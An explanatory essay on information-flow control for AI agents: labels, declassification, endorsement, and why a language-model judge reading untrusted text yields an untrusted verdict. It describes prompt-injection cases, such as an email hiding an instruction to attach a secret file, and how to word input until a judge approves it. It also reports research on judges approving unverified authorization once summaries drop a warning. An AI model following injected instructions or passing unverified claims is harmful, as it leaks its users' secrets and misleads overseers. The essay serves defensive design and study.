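# Language models that decide which data may be released or trusted

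## Labels, releases and upgrades of trust

Information-flow control is a computer security technique that restricts where data may go after a program has read it. Ordinary access control determines only whether a program may open a file, not what the program then does with the contents. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, recording who may read it or how far its source should be trusted. The system keeps these labels attached as programs copy and combine the data, and checks them before anything leaves the system or has a lasting effect. The technique grew out of military computing in the 1970s. In the past few years, researchers have applied it to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, files or a browser.

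Under strict rules, a label on data can only become more restrictive, but a system that can never relax a label is of little use. A firm may need to publish an average salary although each salary is secret, and a clerk must sometimes act on a letter from a stranger. Working systems therefore need points at which a person or program can make data less secret or mark untrusted data as trusted. In an agent, these decisions usually depend on what a text means, so a language model is an obvious candidate to make them, but an attacker may have written the text.

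### Two kinds of label and one rule for combining them

Suppose Dana runs a small publishing house and uses an assistant that can read her inbox and private files and send messages. A stranger, Rudi, has written to ask when the spring catalogue will come out. The date is in Dana's planning file, next to her printing costs. Dana tells the assistant to look up the date and reply to Rudi.

Two properties of the data matter here, confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality concerns who may read the data, and in the simplest scheme it has two levels, public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high). Integrity concerns how far one can trust the source, and its two levels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Each pair of levels forms a lattice, meaning a partially ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound, or join. The symbol ⊑ denotes the order and ⊔ the join. Data may flow from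 a lower level to a higher one, so L ⊑ H and T ⊑ U. Trusted data is at the bottom of its lattice because it may go anywhere, while untrusted data must stay out of places that depend on trust.

Derived data takes the join of its sources' labels: L ⊔ H = H and T ⊔ U = U. The result is therefore secret if any source is secret, and untrusted if any source is untrusted. The restrictive label that data inherits is its taint. Denning showed why the rule has to take this form in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Suppose a system allowed c := a + b but forbade c := a. A program could set b to zero and move a into c anyway, so the result's label must be at least as restrictive as the label of every source. It need not be more restrictive, because if a and b may each flow to c separately, a program can move them there one at a time and then combine them.

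A full label pairs the two properties, giving four combinations, from (T, L) at the bottom to (U, H) at the top. In Dana's case they are as follows, counting Rudi's email as public because its author already knows its contents.

| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | trusted | public | everyone |
| Rudi's email | untrusted | public | Dana, Rudi |
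| Planning file | trusted | secret | Dana |
| Draft reply, made from all of these | untrusted | secret | Dana |

The last column shows a finer confidentiality label, used in the agent system FIDES from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). Each label is a set of permitted readers, and the join is the intersection of the sets, since only someone entitled to read every source may read the result. The planning file removes Rudi from the set, so a rule that lets a message go only to people entitled to read its contents will stop the reply.

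Such a rule matters even when there is no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a user, Alex, whose inbox contains a preview of the quarterly sales from Priya and a question from Marco, who is not authorised to see them. An assistant that has read both emails produces text with the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, and may not send it to Marco unprompted. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could have sent him the reply.

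Confidentiality was formalized before integrity. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) precisely defined security and compromise within a general model of a computer system. In the military scheme that followed, a process may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it, so that information moves upward. These rules do nothing to keep data correct, a problem Kenneth Biba addressed in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Biba separated direct threats, such as a hostile program overwriting a database, from indirect ones, in which a sound program malfunctions because it uses bad data from elsewhere. He compared the first to a knife attack and the second to poison in food. Stopping indirect threats requires knowing, at each access, where information came from and by what path, which is what an integrity label preserves.

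Simple label tracking misses a kind of leak that Denning called an implicit flow. In Denning's example, "if a = 0 then b := 0", b starts out nonzero, so anyone who inspects b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Copying a value, by contrast, is an explicit flow. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that FIDES restricts explicit flows, so a person who can watch which tools the agent calls may still infer a little about the secrets behind its choices. They judged a guarantee that also covered implicit flows too restrictive, since it would in effect forbid an agent to write anywhere public once it had read anything secret.

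### Prompt injection and label creep

Agents face a version of Biba's indirect threat called prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in data the agent reads so that the agent will follow it as an instruction. For example, Rudi's email might ask about the catalogue and then, further down, tell the assistant to attach the whole planning file. Dana would see a strange footer, but the model receives a single run of text. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that no syntax separates the message from the instruction. Newer models resist the obvious attempts fairly well, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

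Labels offer protection even if the model fails to detect an instruction injected into an email and tries to follow it. The system marks the email as untrusted on arrival, and a rule then blocks consequential actions, such as sending a message, whenever untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take them.

But the same rule also stops the honest reply, and language models make this problem much worse than it is in ordinary software. In a conventional program, one can see that x := y + 1 depends only on y. A language model processes its whole conversation at once, and any part of the input may affect any word of the output. The safe course, which FIDES follows by default, is to give each output the join of the labels of everything in the model's context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats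 more precise tracking through a model as an open problem and warns that without it, labels tend to "explode" until every piece of data depends on everything.

The older name for this is label creep. Stefan, Russo and colleagues define it in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* as the state in which the label of a computation's context has become so restrictive that the computation can no longer have any useful effect on the outside world. Dana's assistant reaches this state as soon as it has read Rudi's email and the planning file, because its conversation then carries the label (U, H). If Dana asks it in the same conversation to tell her accountant that lunch is at one, the draft inherits that label, and the rules block the message even though it uses nothing from either document. Microsoft acknowledges that this also happens in its own agent framework,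 where the rest of a run is untrusted after one untrusted item enters the context, unless the developer explicitly removes it.

Programmers have long limited label creep by doing sensitive work in a separate compartment. Stefan and colleagues provide an operation that runs a computation on restricted data, then restores the surrounding program's earlier label and returns the result in a sealed, labelled container. The surrounding program takes on the stricter label only if it opens the container. Agent designers have since adopted this technique.

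In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss in completed tasks from using labels at up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. They argue that the comparison is unfair to the labels, because earlier tests gave the protected agent no human help but let the unprotected one take every consequential action without asking, as if a person were there to approve each of them. The figure is better read as work that needs a decision from outside the label rules than as work that labels make impossible.

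### Lowering secrecy and raising trust

Declassification lowers the confidentiality label of data so that more parties may receive the data. Endorsement raises the integrity label of data from untrusted to trusted. Both are downgrades because they make the label less restrictive. A gate is the point where a system allows or refuses a downgrade, or an action that depends on one.

Dana's reply needs both an endorsement and a declassification. Endorsing Rudi's email changes its label from (U, L) to (T, L), so the assistant may then act in a context that contains it. The draft is still secret because of the planning file. Declassifying the publication date changes the date's label to (T, L), but this helps only if the model that writes the reply has seen the date and not the rest of the file. Otherwise the join still makes the draft secret.

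Endorsing data changes its label but not its text. If Rudi's email contains an injected instruction, endorsing the email makes that instruction trusted too, so endorsing a piece of data is a larger step than approving one action. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email that lists ten tasks for the agent. In their design, the user can either endorse the email once and let the agent work through the list, or leave it untrusted and approve ten separate calls. They offer no such shortcut for declassification, arguing that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation for a blanket release.

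A decision to release data has several parts, and a system can get one right while neglecting another. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort the research on these decisions by four questions.

One can specify exactly what the system may release. Let s be the function that maps a secret value to what an outsider observes. Complete secrecy, called noninterference, requires s(m) = s(n) for every two possible secrets m and n. To release only whether a secret number is odd or even, one requires s(m) = s(n) just for those m and n that are both odd or both even. The outsider can then learn whether the number is odd or even, but nothing else about it. In Dana's case, two planning files with the same date but different printing costs must produce the same reply to Rudi. Ordinary software that copies out the date field meets this condition. A language model that can see the costs is not guaranteed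 to meet it, because the costs might affect its wording.

Robust declassification is the requirement that an attacker be unable to control what is released. Sabelfeld and Sands imagine a shop whose policy allows it to reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits, a few purchases reveal the whole number, even though each release obeys the policy. Dana faces the same risk if the wording of Rudi's email can determine which line of the planning file the assistant quotes.

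A policy can restrict where release happens by specifying the levels between which data may move, for instance only by way of a special declassifying level. It can also specify the places in the code where release is allowed. An agent with a single gate in front of its sending tool is easier to check than one in which any summarising step may also remove a label.

A policy can specify *when* data may be released. A seller may release a software key once payment has arrived, and Dana may be content to give out the date once the printer has confirmed it. Timing also includes how fast information is released. A password check reveals only whether one guess was right, but enough guesses reveal the password, so a harmless release may become harmful if it is repeated a million times.

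The questions of when data may be released and who controls the release also apply to endorsement, the decision to trust data. A system may trust a message only after verifying a digital signature, which restricts when endorsement can happen. To restrict who controls endorsement, Sabelfeld and Sands suggest that untrusted data should not influence the decision.

They also considered the question of why data is released, but left it out because the reasons for a release belong to the design of a particular application and are settled before anyone writes code. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can work out in advance which permissions it needs. An agent, however, gets its task from the user in ordinary language, and the task may change along the way, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out. The reason for a release may therefore first appear in a sentence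 that Dana typed a minute ago. Something has to interpret that sentence while the system is running, which is the best argument for having a language model decide whether to allow the release.

### What the guarantee rests on

The argument against letting a language model make these decisions starts from the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security guarantee to hold. With information-flow control, these include the labels, the machinery that propagates them and the reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action. Biba's report says that a reference monitor must check every access, resist tampering and provably enforce the stated policy. Any component that decides whether data may be released or trusted becomes part of the trusted computing base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a language model in that role fails the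 requirement of proof, because there is no precise specification of what it should allow and attackers can look for inputs that it misjudges.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the model that runs the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats every model as untrusted. Costa and colleagues, and later Kolluri and colleagues, treat the main model as trusted and assume that attacks arrive through the data. Costa and colleagues add, however, that models make harmful mistakes even when all their data is sound.

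That assumption is easier to defend if the main model never receives hostile text. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides the work between two models to achieve this. The planner takes the user's request and chooses actions, but receives no untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and cannot call tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, stores results under names such as VAR1 and passes only the names to the planner.

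In Dana's case, the planner requests Rudi's email, and the controller fetches it and returns the variable name VAR1. The planner then requests the planning file and gets VAR2. Next, it has the quarantined model write an answer from VAR1 and VAR2, which the controller stores as VAR3. The planner then has the controller send VAR3 to the address Dana supplied. The planner's context still carries the label (T, L) because nothing from the email or the file has entered it. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the wording of VAR3 but cannot make the planner call another tool.

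Dana therefore doesn't have to give the endorsement, but she still has to approve the declassification because VAR3 carries the label (U, H). The exception is when the system treats her order to send as consent to the release. Microsoft's sample policy for a chat tool does this, allowing a message through whenever the decision to send it arose in a trusted context.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contains. Answering Rudi's question about the date is data-independent, but "Do what Rudi's email asks" is not, because the planner must learn what the email contains before it can choose its next step. It must either read the email and accept the taint, or wait for an endorsement. Results from Kolluri and colleagues fit this division, as their agent needed no human interventions on WASP, a set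 of agent security tests made up entirely of data-independent tasks. For the remaining tasks, Willison had already allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model picks from a fixed set of categories and the controller checks that the answer is in the set before passing it on. FIDES generalises this to typed answers such as a yes or a no.

The design also has a hole. Had Dana left out the address, the planner would have had the quarantined model extract it from the email, and an injected line could have substituted a different one. The planner would pass it on unseen, having chosen the right tool and handed it the wrong value. In 2025 Willison welcomed a successor from Google DeepMind, CaMeL, which addresses a flaw in the two-model design by checking the inputs and outputs of each step to make sure that data goes only where it should. Such a check can detect that an address came from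 an untrusted email. Whether to use the address all the same is again a question of endorsement, and the candidates for answering it are few:

- a model judge, meaning a language model whose verdict opens or closes the gate;
- a person, usually the user, who approves the downgrade or the action that needs it;
- a fixed rule, written in advance and applied by ordinary software.

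## Why a verdict on untrusted content is itself untrusted

Suppose Dana's developer uses a separate language model as a judge. The judge reads Rudi's email before the assistant acts on it, and if the judge says the email is safe to trust, the system endorses it. This check resembles a spam filter and may stop most attacks. But the verdict depends on the email, which Rudi wrote. Under the label rules, the verdict is therefore as untrusted as the email, and an endorsement that depends on it leaves the email untrusted.

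### Following the label through the gate

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) introduces the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which one can follow a label through every step of such a gate. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language made of functions, with commands for conversing with a model and labels on every value. The paper proves the language's security theorems in the proof checker Lean, and the proofs cover the interpreter that runs the agent.

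In LLMbda, the current point in the program also has a label. This program-counter label, written pc, records what has influenced the decision to run the current line, and it starts as trusted and public. If a program branches on an untrusted value, the lines inside the branch run under an untrusted pc, because whoever controls the value controls whether those lines run. The calculus uses pc to catch the implicit flows that Denning described.

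With x for the email and v for the verdict, Dana's gate comes down to two lines:

```
v := judge(x)
if v = "safe" then endorse x
```

In the pairs used so far, the labels develop as follows.

1. The email x arrives with the label (U, L), untrusted and public.
2. The system sends x to the judge. A conversation takes the join of the labels of all the messages sent in it, so the judge's conversation now carries (U, L).
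3. A model's reply takes the label of the conversation that produced it, so v carries (U, L) as well.
4. The program branches on v, and pc becomes (U, L) inside the branch.
5. The endorsement runs under that pc, and its result cannot be more trusted than pc. The email comes out with the label (U, L), just as it went in.

Step 5 follows from LLMbda's rule for endorsement, which gives the result this label:

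pc ⊔ ⟨l₁←, l₂→⟩

The target label l₁ is the one the programmer requests, and l₂ is the label the value already has. The arrow ← selects the integrity half of a label, → selects the confidentiality half, and the angle brackets combine two halves into one label. An endorsement therefore takes its integrity from the target label and its confidentiality from the value's existing label, then joins the result with pc. Three cases with (T, L) as the target show what the rule does.

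| pc | Label of the value | Label after endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| (T, L) | (U, L) | (T, L): now trusted |
| (T, L) | (U, H) | (T, H): now trusted, still secret |
| (U, L) | (U, L) | (U, L): no change |

Garby and colleagues call an endorsement like the one in the last row inert. They were concerned with a different danger, that an attacker could influence the model-written code an agent runs and insert an endorsement into it. Code built from untrusted data runs under an untrusted pc, so the inserted endorsement has no effect. The same limit makes an endorsement based on the judge's verdict ineffective.

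The same problem arises when the judge is an ordinary program. Garby and colleagues show this with a membership test, in which a program checks that a value is on a fixed list and then endorses it. Because the check reads the untrusted value, branching on the result raises pc, and the endorsement has no effect. Their fix is to endorse a copy of the value first and then test the copy. If the copy is on the list, the program returns it as trusted. Otherwise, it returns the original value, which is still untrusted.

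An untrusted label on a verdict therefore records what the verdict depends on, so a correct verdict can still be untrusted. A programmer could treat a judge like the list, endorsing the email first and asking the judge afterwards whether to use it. The label rules would allow this, but only because the program had already trusted the email, including any injected instructions, before the judge read it. An attacker could then get through any text that leads the judge to approve it, whereas the list would let through only one of its listed values.

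### The regress

If the developer could endorse the verdict v before branching on it, pc would stay trusted inside the branch and the email's endorsement would work, but something has to justify endorsing v. Suppose the developer adds a second judge, which reviews v and returns a verdict v₁. Because the second judge has read v, v₁ is also untrusted, and an endorsement of v that depends on v₁ has no effect. A third judge that reviews v₁ returns an untrusted v₂ for the same reason, as does each further judge that reviews the verdict before it.

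A majority vote of five verdicts on the same untrusted email is still untrusted, because its label is the join of five untrusted labels. Five judges may well make fewer mistakes than one, but the label does not measure how often a judge is wrong. The chain of verdicts ends only where the program endorses something without consulting a verdict that depends on the email, in which case the programmer, rather than any judge, has decided to trust it.

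Garby and colleagues also consider a programmer who endorses the verdict and then uses it to endorse the email. They call this a cascade, because the first endorsement enables the second. To block cascades, they add a mark to the integrity label to show that a value has already passed through an endorsement. A wrapper around the endorse command adds the mark, and halts the program if the value already has it. If the program branches on a marked verdict, everything inside the branch gets the mark too, so trying to endorse the email there halts the program.

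The wrapper is meant to stop attacker-controlled data from determining whether an endorsement takes place. Garby and colleagues do not yet have a full mathematical definition of this property. They point to two programs that always return the same value with the same label, so their results do not show that only one lets an attacker control whether an endorsement takes place. That program endorses one untrusted value and uses it to decide whether to endorse another. The other program makes the choice first and then endorses the outcome unconditionally.

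### Robust declassification

Researchers faced the same circularity long before language models, in programs that release secrets. In 2001 Zdancewic and Myers introduced robust declassification for abstract systems that move from state to state. Under robust declassification, an active attacker, who can change untrusted data and code, should learn no more than a passive one, who only watches. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2006) restated the idea for a programming language.

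Myers and colleagues call a program robust if an attacker who cannot tell two secrets apart with one attack cannot do so with any other. Their definition treats a program c as having slots that an attacker may fill with code. Here c[a] is the program with attack a in the slots, and M₁ and M₂ are two starting memories that differ in their secrets. The program is robust if, whenever c[a] looks the same to the attacker from M₁ as from M₂, c[a′] also looks the same from both, for every other attack a′. The definition excludes attacks that only make the program run forever. Checking robustness takes four runs, two secrets under each of two attacks, whereas ordinary noninterference needs only two.

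*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives a one-line example of a violation, p := u × s. The attacker can read p but not the secret s, and can change u, which starts at zero. If s is 7, a passive attacker sees 0 and learns nothing. An active attacker sets u to 1 and reads 7.

To enforce robustness, Myers and colleagues check programs before they run, and allow a declassification only where both the data and pc are trusted. The first condition stops an attacker from swapping in a different secret, and the second stops an attacker from deciding whether the release happens. A judge that reads Rudi's email and decides whether to release the publication date fails the pc condition, because Rudi's wording affects whether the date is released, even though the date comes from Dana's own file and is trusted.

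Myers and colleagues found the requirement too strict for many useful programs. For example, a shop that sells information must let an untrusted buyer choose an item, and the seller doesn't care which one as long as the buyer pays. The researchers therefore allow the program to endorse the buyer's choice. They define a weaker guarantee, qualified robustness, which treats every endorsed value as if it could have been anything. On this reading, an endorsement is appropriate when the security policy allows any value.

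That is a hard test for a model judge. If Dana's developer endorses the verdict, the guarantee covers the rest of the program whether the verdict is yes or no, but it doesn't assume the verdict is correct. The seller can accept that because either item is for sale, but Dana can't, because the gate is meant to produce different outcomes for a yes and a no.

Their system also rejects a program with the same structure as the judge's gate. An untrusted variable decides whether the program endorses a value, and that value then decides whether it declassifies a secret. The attacker can switch the release on or off by switching the endorsement on or off, without touching the declassification directly. The 2006 system rejects the program at compile time because the endorsement sits under an untrusted pc. LLMbda, which checks labels as the program runs, executes such an endorsement but leaves the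 label unchanged.

### Transparent endorsement

Robust declassification makes secrecy depend on integrity, since only trusted data may lose its secrecy. In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) added the reverse dependency with transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse data only if whoever supplied it could have read it. They call a write opaque if the writer cannot read the result, and treat endorsing such data as unsafe.

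A sealed-bid auction shows why a verdict on untrusted content is itself untrusted. Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer they both trust, and neither may see the other's bid. The system labels both bids as secret from both bidders. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus one" as his own, because a secret value may flow into a variable that is equally secret. If Alice bids 100, the auctioneer receives 101 from Bob, endorses it as Bob's genuine bid and declares him the winner. Every declassification in the protocol satisfies the earlier rules. The mistake was to endorse a number that Bob could not have known. If the labels let each bidder read their own bid, the rules no longer allow Alice's bid to flow into Bob's.

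The formal condition swaps the roles of secrets and attacks in robust declassification. If two attacks produce the same trusted results as each other with one secret, they must also do so with any other secret. Cecchetti and colleagues exclude some degenerate cases, such as a choice between identical secrets. Outside those cases, the condition guarantees that secrets cannot change how much an attacker influences trusted data.

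Dana's draft reply carries the label (U, H). Robust declassification forbids releasing it because it is untrusted. Transparent endorsement forbids trusting it because it is secret, and Rudi may have shaped text that he can't read, for instance by asking for a "reference number" that the model fills in from the printing costs. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that in their language, data that is both secret and untrusted can never influence anything public or trusted, so no order of downgrades can make the finished draft public or trusted.

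The worst place for a judge is therefore at the end of the process, where it reads the draft and decides whether to send it. The two conditions do permit earlier downgrades. Rudi can read his own email, so the system may endorse it, and the planning file is trusted, so the system may declassify the date. A reply composed from those two pieces is labelled (T, L). Dana must still have a reason to endorse the email, but she no longer needs a verdict on text that already mixes Rudi's words with her secrets. LLMbda's endorse rule is more permissive, as the second row of the table above shows.

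Kanniwadi and Myers restate both conditions in terms of what an attacker can do. A program has robust declassification if every attacker has an equivalent one that changes nothing. It has transparent endorsement if every attacker has an equivalent one that reads nothing. An attacker that reads nothing cannot do what Bob did, which they call mauling, meaning altering a value as a function of data one may not be able to see. They also prove, with the Rocq proof checker, that in programs that pass their checks, an attacker has no more power than one who can only supply the inputs to endorsements and read the outputs of declassifications. A reviewer can then concentrate on the downgrade statements, but if one of them depends on a model's verdict, the reviewer has to examine the model too.

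### When models vouch for each other

In the circular reasoning described so far, an attacker writes text that influences the verdict on that same text. Circular reasoning can also occur without an attacker, when one model outputs a claim, a second model confirms it, and the system treats the confirmation as evidence.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes this as a failure to track warrant, the chain of observations and valid inferences that supports a proposition. Semantic laundering occurs when a proposition with weak warrant crosses a boundary, such as a tool call, and the system then treats it as strongly warranted although no relevant inference took place. In the paper's main example, an agent calls a tool named "risk expert", which uses another language model to give an opinion of the risk. The agent's software records the opinion as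 a tool result, in the same category as a row from a database.

Their theorem of inevitable self-licensing rests on three assumptions about such a system:

1. The agent's statements and the outputs of its tools belong to a single type of proposition, P, and the system treats them as interchangeable.
2. The system accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. The system gives each proposition a status, which determines whether it may assert the proposition outright, assert it conditionally or must refuse, and text generated by models can influence that status.

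In the proof sketch, the agent generates a claim, p₁, and a tool passes it to a second model, which returns p₂. By the second assumption, p₂ counts as an observation, and by the third, it can help determine the status of p₁. But by the first assumption, p₂ is the same type of thing as p₁, so the status of propositions in P depends partly on other propositions in P. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that such a system cannot avoid circular justification, even with a stronger second model.

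The argument shows that untrusted content influences the resulting status, but not that the status is wrong. A referee's report can be informative even though both it and the paper it assesses consist of human claims. The last step of the proof also describes p₁ and p₂ as products of the same epistemic process, but the assumptions establish only that they have the same type. Whether two models fail in the same way depends on the models.

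Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of an agent's 100 claims are right, and a judge approves 90 per cent of the right claims and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. It approves 72 right claims and 6 wrong ones, so an approved claim is right about 92 per cent of the time. The approval is useful even though both models produce only text. But if the judge shares the agent's blind spots and approves 90 per cent of the wrong claims too, it approves 72 right claims and 18 wrong ones, and an approved claim is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as without the judge.

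Romanchuk and Bondar would reply that this is reliability, which is not what they mean by warrant. They adopt the view that a proposition's standing depends only on its connection to observations and accepted rules of inference, not on the quality of whatever generated it. On that view, a better judge adds nothing to that standing, almost by definition. But the error rate matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to install a gate, and they can learn it only by measuring.

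Under the paper's own definitions, an inference adds warrant if it brings in new observations or newly validated rules. A judge that looks up the printer's order before confirming a publication date has an observation that the agent lacked, so its verdict is not circular in the paper's sense. Neither is the verdict of a judge that runs a proof checker on a claimed proof. The theorem therefore applies to judges that merely reread what the agent already had.

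As a remedy, they propose sorting tools into observers, which report on the outside world; computations, which transform existing observations; and generators, which produce new propositions. A system that never counts generators' output as observations cannot launder claims in this way. The judge that looked up the printer's order is hard to classify, because its report is generated text based on a real observation. It is sensible to pass on the order record itself as evidence and leave out the judge's account of it.

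Sorting tools this way does not stop Rudi. A search of Dana's inbox is an observer, and it accurately reports that an email contains certain words, but that is no reason to obey them. A judge that never sees untrusted text can still approve another model's ordinary mistake. A gate may have both problems, and an attacker then makes its error rate worse. The judge in the example above approved 30 per cent of wrong claims when those claims were ordinary mistakes. An attacker who can keep rewording an email until the judge accepts it may succeed more often.

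### Where the regress can stop

A designer can stipulate that the judge is trusted and endorse its verdicts unconditionally. Garby and colleagues do something similar with the planner in their agent, Randori. The planner writes endorsements into its code before it receives any untrusted data, so they rest on the trust the designers deliberately placed in it. Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without attacks, allowing endorsement raised the number of completed runs from 30 to 36 out of 48 with one model and from 26 to 31 with another, though these differences are within the margin of error. With endorsement allowed, Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs across three models.

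Such trust is easier to justify for a planner that has not read the attacker's text than for a judge whose job is to read it. Even with a trusted planner, Randori sometimes has to endorse an account number taken from an untrusted file, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their rules control who may order that endorsement but not which account number gets through. Systems usually stipulate that people are trusted too. If Dana has read Rudi's email, her approval also depends on his words, but the system accepts it as trusted because the data and the policy are hers.

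The verdict can also come from evidence other than x. If Rudi's email gives a postal address for the catalogue, the assistant can compare it with the one in Dana's address book. Rudi can make the comparison fail by giving a different address, but he can't make it accept that address. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) builds on this idea because a value shown to a second model "can argue for itself". The comparison still reads x, so its result formally inherits the untrusted label, and the program has to endorse a copy first, as with the membership test. But the attacker can do less with his influence over the result.

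The remaining option is to accept that the verdict may be wrong and limit its effects. Willison's fixed categories do this, and Garby and colleagues give an example in which the category chosen for an email becomes the subject line of the reply. An attacker who fully controls the choice among n categories controls at most log₂ n bits, or three bits for eight categories, although Garby and colleagues have not yet formally proved this bound.

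Such a limit has to apply to everything the judge lets through, not just to its verdict. A yes-or-no verdict is a single bit, but if a yes endorses Rudi's whole email, that bit admits as many words as he wrote. If the judge can choose only between sending Rudi the catalogue date and sending him nothing, the most he can gain by fooling it is the date.

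## Label changes that happen without a stated decision

The rules for endorsement and declassification apply only where a program requests one of these operations, but a label can also become less restrictive without a request. For example, a model that rewrites a text may drop a warning about how far to trust the text. Some systems also relax labels by design. They estimate which inputs affected an output and apply only those inputs' labels to it.

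### A warning lost in a summary

Suppose a freelance designer tells Dana's assistant that Dana has agreed to show him the printing costs. The assistant cannot check this, so it records the claim in its notes as unverified. Later, a model shortens the notes to save space and keeps only that the designer is authorized to see the costs. When he asks for the figures, a model judge reads the entry and approves the request. Nobody attacked the system, and the designer may have misremembered, but the system now treats an untrusted claim as trusted, though nobody endorsed it.

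In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) calls this verification-status laundering. The claim gains credibility because a few words are missing, rather than by passing through a tool as in semantic laundering.

To measure the effect on judges, Hu wrote 40 risky requests and 16 safe ones. The risky requests are legitimate only if someone has verified the authorization, such as giving a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard. The safe ones are routine, such as adding a new employee to a shared calendar. Each judge saw every request under four conditions:

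- no claim of authorization;
- an unverified claim, "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized";
- a bare claim, "this action is authorized";
- a verified claim, "VERIFIED: this action is authorized".

The judges were nine open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and two hosted models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the per cent approval of the risky requests for four of the judges. For the open-weight models, this is the average probability of the answer "approve", not a count of decisions.

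| Judge | No claim | Unverified claim | Bare claim | Verified claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

Removing the warning raised approval from 5 to 60 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9 to 98 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B. Both models then approved an unverified claim of authorization about as often as a verified one. Qwen2.5-3B approved any claim of authorization even with the warning in place. Only five of the eleven judges responded clearly to the warning, so only those five could lose much protection when it was removed.

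The bare claim omits the words "Planner-Agent asserts that" as well as the warning, so the judge isn't told the source of the claim either. Naming the source gives little protection on its own, though. When Hu replaced "unverified" with "requester-reported", a compressed version of Qwen2.5-14B approved 87 per cent of the risky requests, against 16 per cent with the original warning. The risky list includes some mild requests, such as cancelling an optional meeting, which many firms would allow without any check, so the change in approval for the same request is better evidence than the approval rate. Most of the models are small, and stronger ones may respond differently.

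Hu then tested how often ordinary rewriting removes the warning. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, classified 60 summaries and 250 shortened memory notes, with the name of the model that wrote each one hidden. Between 10 and 13 per cent of the summaries presented the authorization as fact. Memory notes lost the warning much more often, at rates from 36 per cent for Mistral-7B to 90 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. But Llama-3.1-8B kept the warning in all 12 of its summaries, so a model that summarizes faithfully may still write unreliable memory notes.

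In an end-to-end test, one model summarized each request and its warning, a second compressed the summary into a memory note, and a third judged the result.

| Judge | Risky requests approved, warning intact | Risky requests approved, after rewriting | Safe requests refused, warning intact | Safe requests refused, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
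| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

The warning had made the judges more likely to refuse all requests, including routine ones. Qwen2.5-14B refused every safe request with the warning present and none once it was gone. The judges were poor at telling safe requests from risky ones with or without the warning, so keeping it would not have been enough to make their decisions reliable.

A better summarizer kept some wording about the missing verification in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent before, but the two judges tested still approved 43 and 48 per cent of the risky requests. The summaries tended to state the authorization first and leave the caveat to a short sentence at the end. When Hu put a warning back at the end of notes that had lost it, approval fell by 15 to 27 percentage points but remained between 41 and 69 per cent.

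One repair is to tell the judge that authorization counts only if someone has explicitly verified it. A claim with no stated status should then count as unverified, but the results depended on the model. The instruction removed the effect for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but made it larger for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many safe requests even when their authorization was marked as verified.

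Putting the status in a separate field of the text also gave mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B kept the warning in every summary when it was written as prose, but in only 10 per cent when it was a field in JSON, a common data format. Qwen2.5-7B did better with JSON, keeping the warning in 85 to 88 per cent of summaries, compared with about 20 to 25 per cent from prose. Hu concludes that systems should carry the status outside the text, attached to the claim, and have the judge read it directly, but does not build such a system.

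With information-flow labels, the system, rather than the model, attaches the label, so a summary of an untrusted note stays untrusted however the model words it. The drawback is label creep, in which more and more data ends up labeled untrusted.

### Dropping labels on purpose

To reduce label creep, a system can try to identify which inputs an output depends on. Suppose Dana asks when a book fair opens, and a search returns the fair's trusted official page and an untrusted forum post. If both give the date, the answer doesn't need the forum post, but the default rule still labels the answer untrusted.

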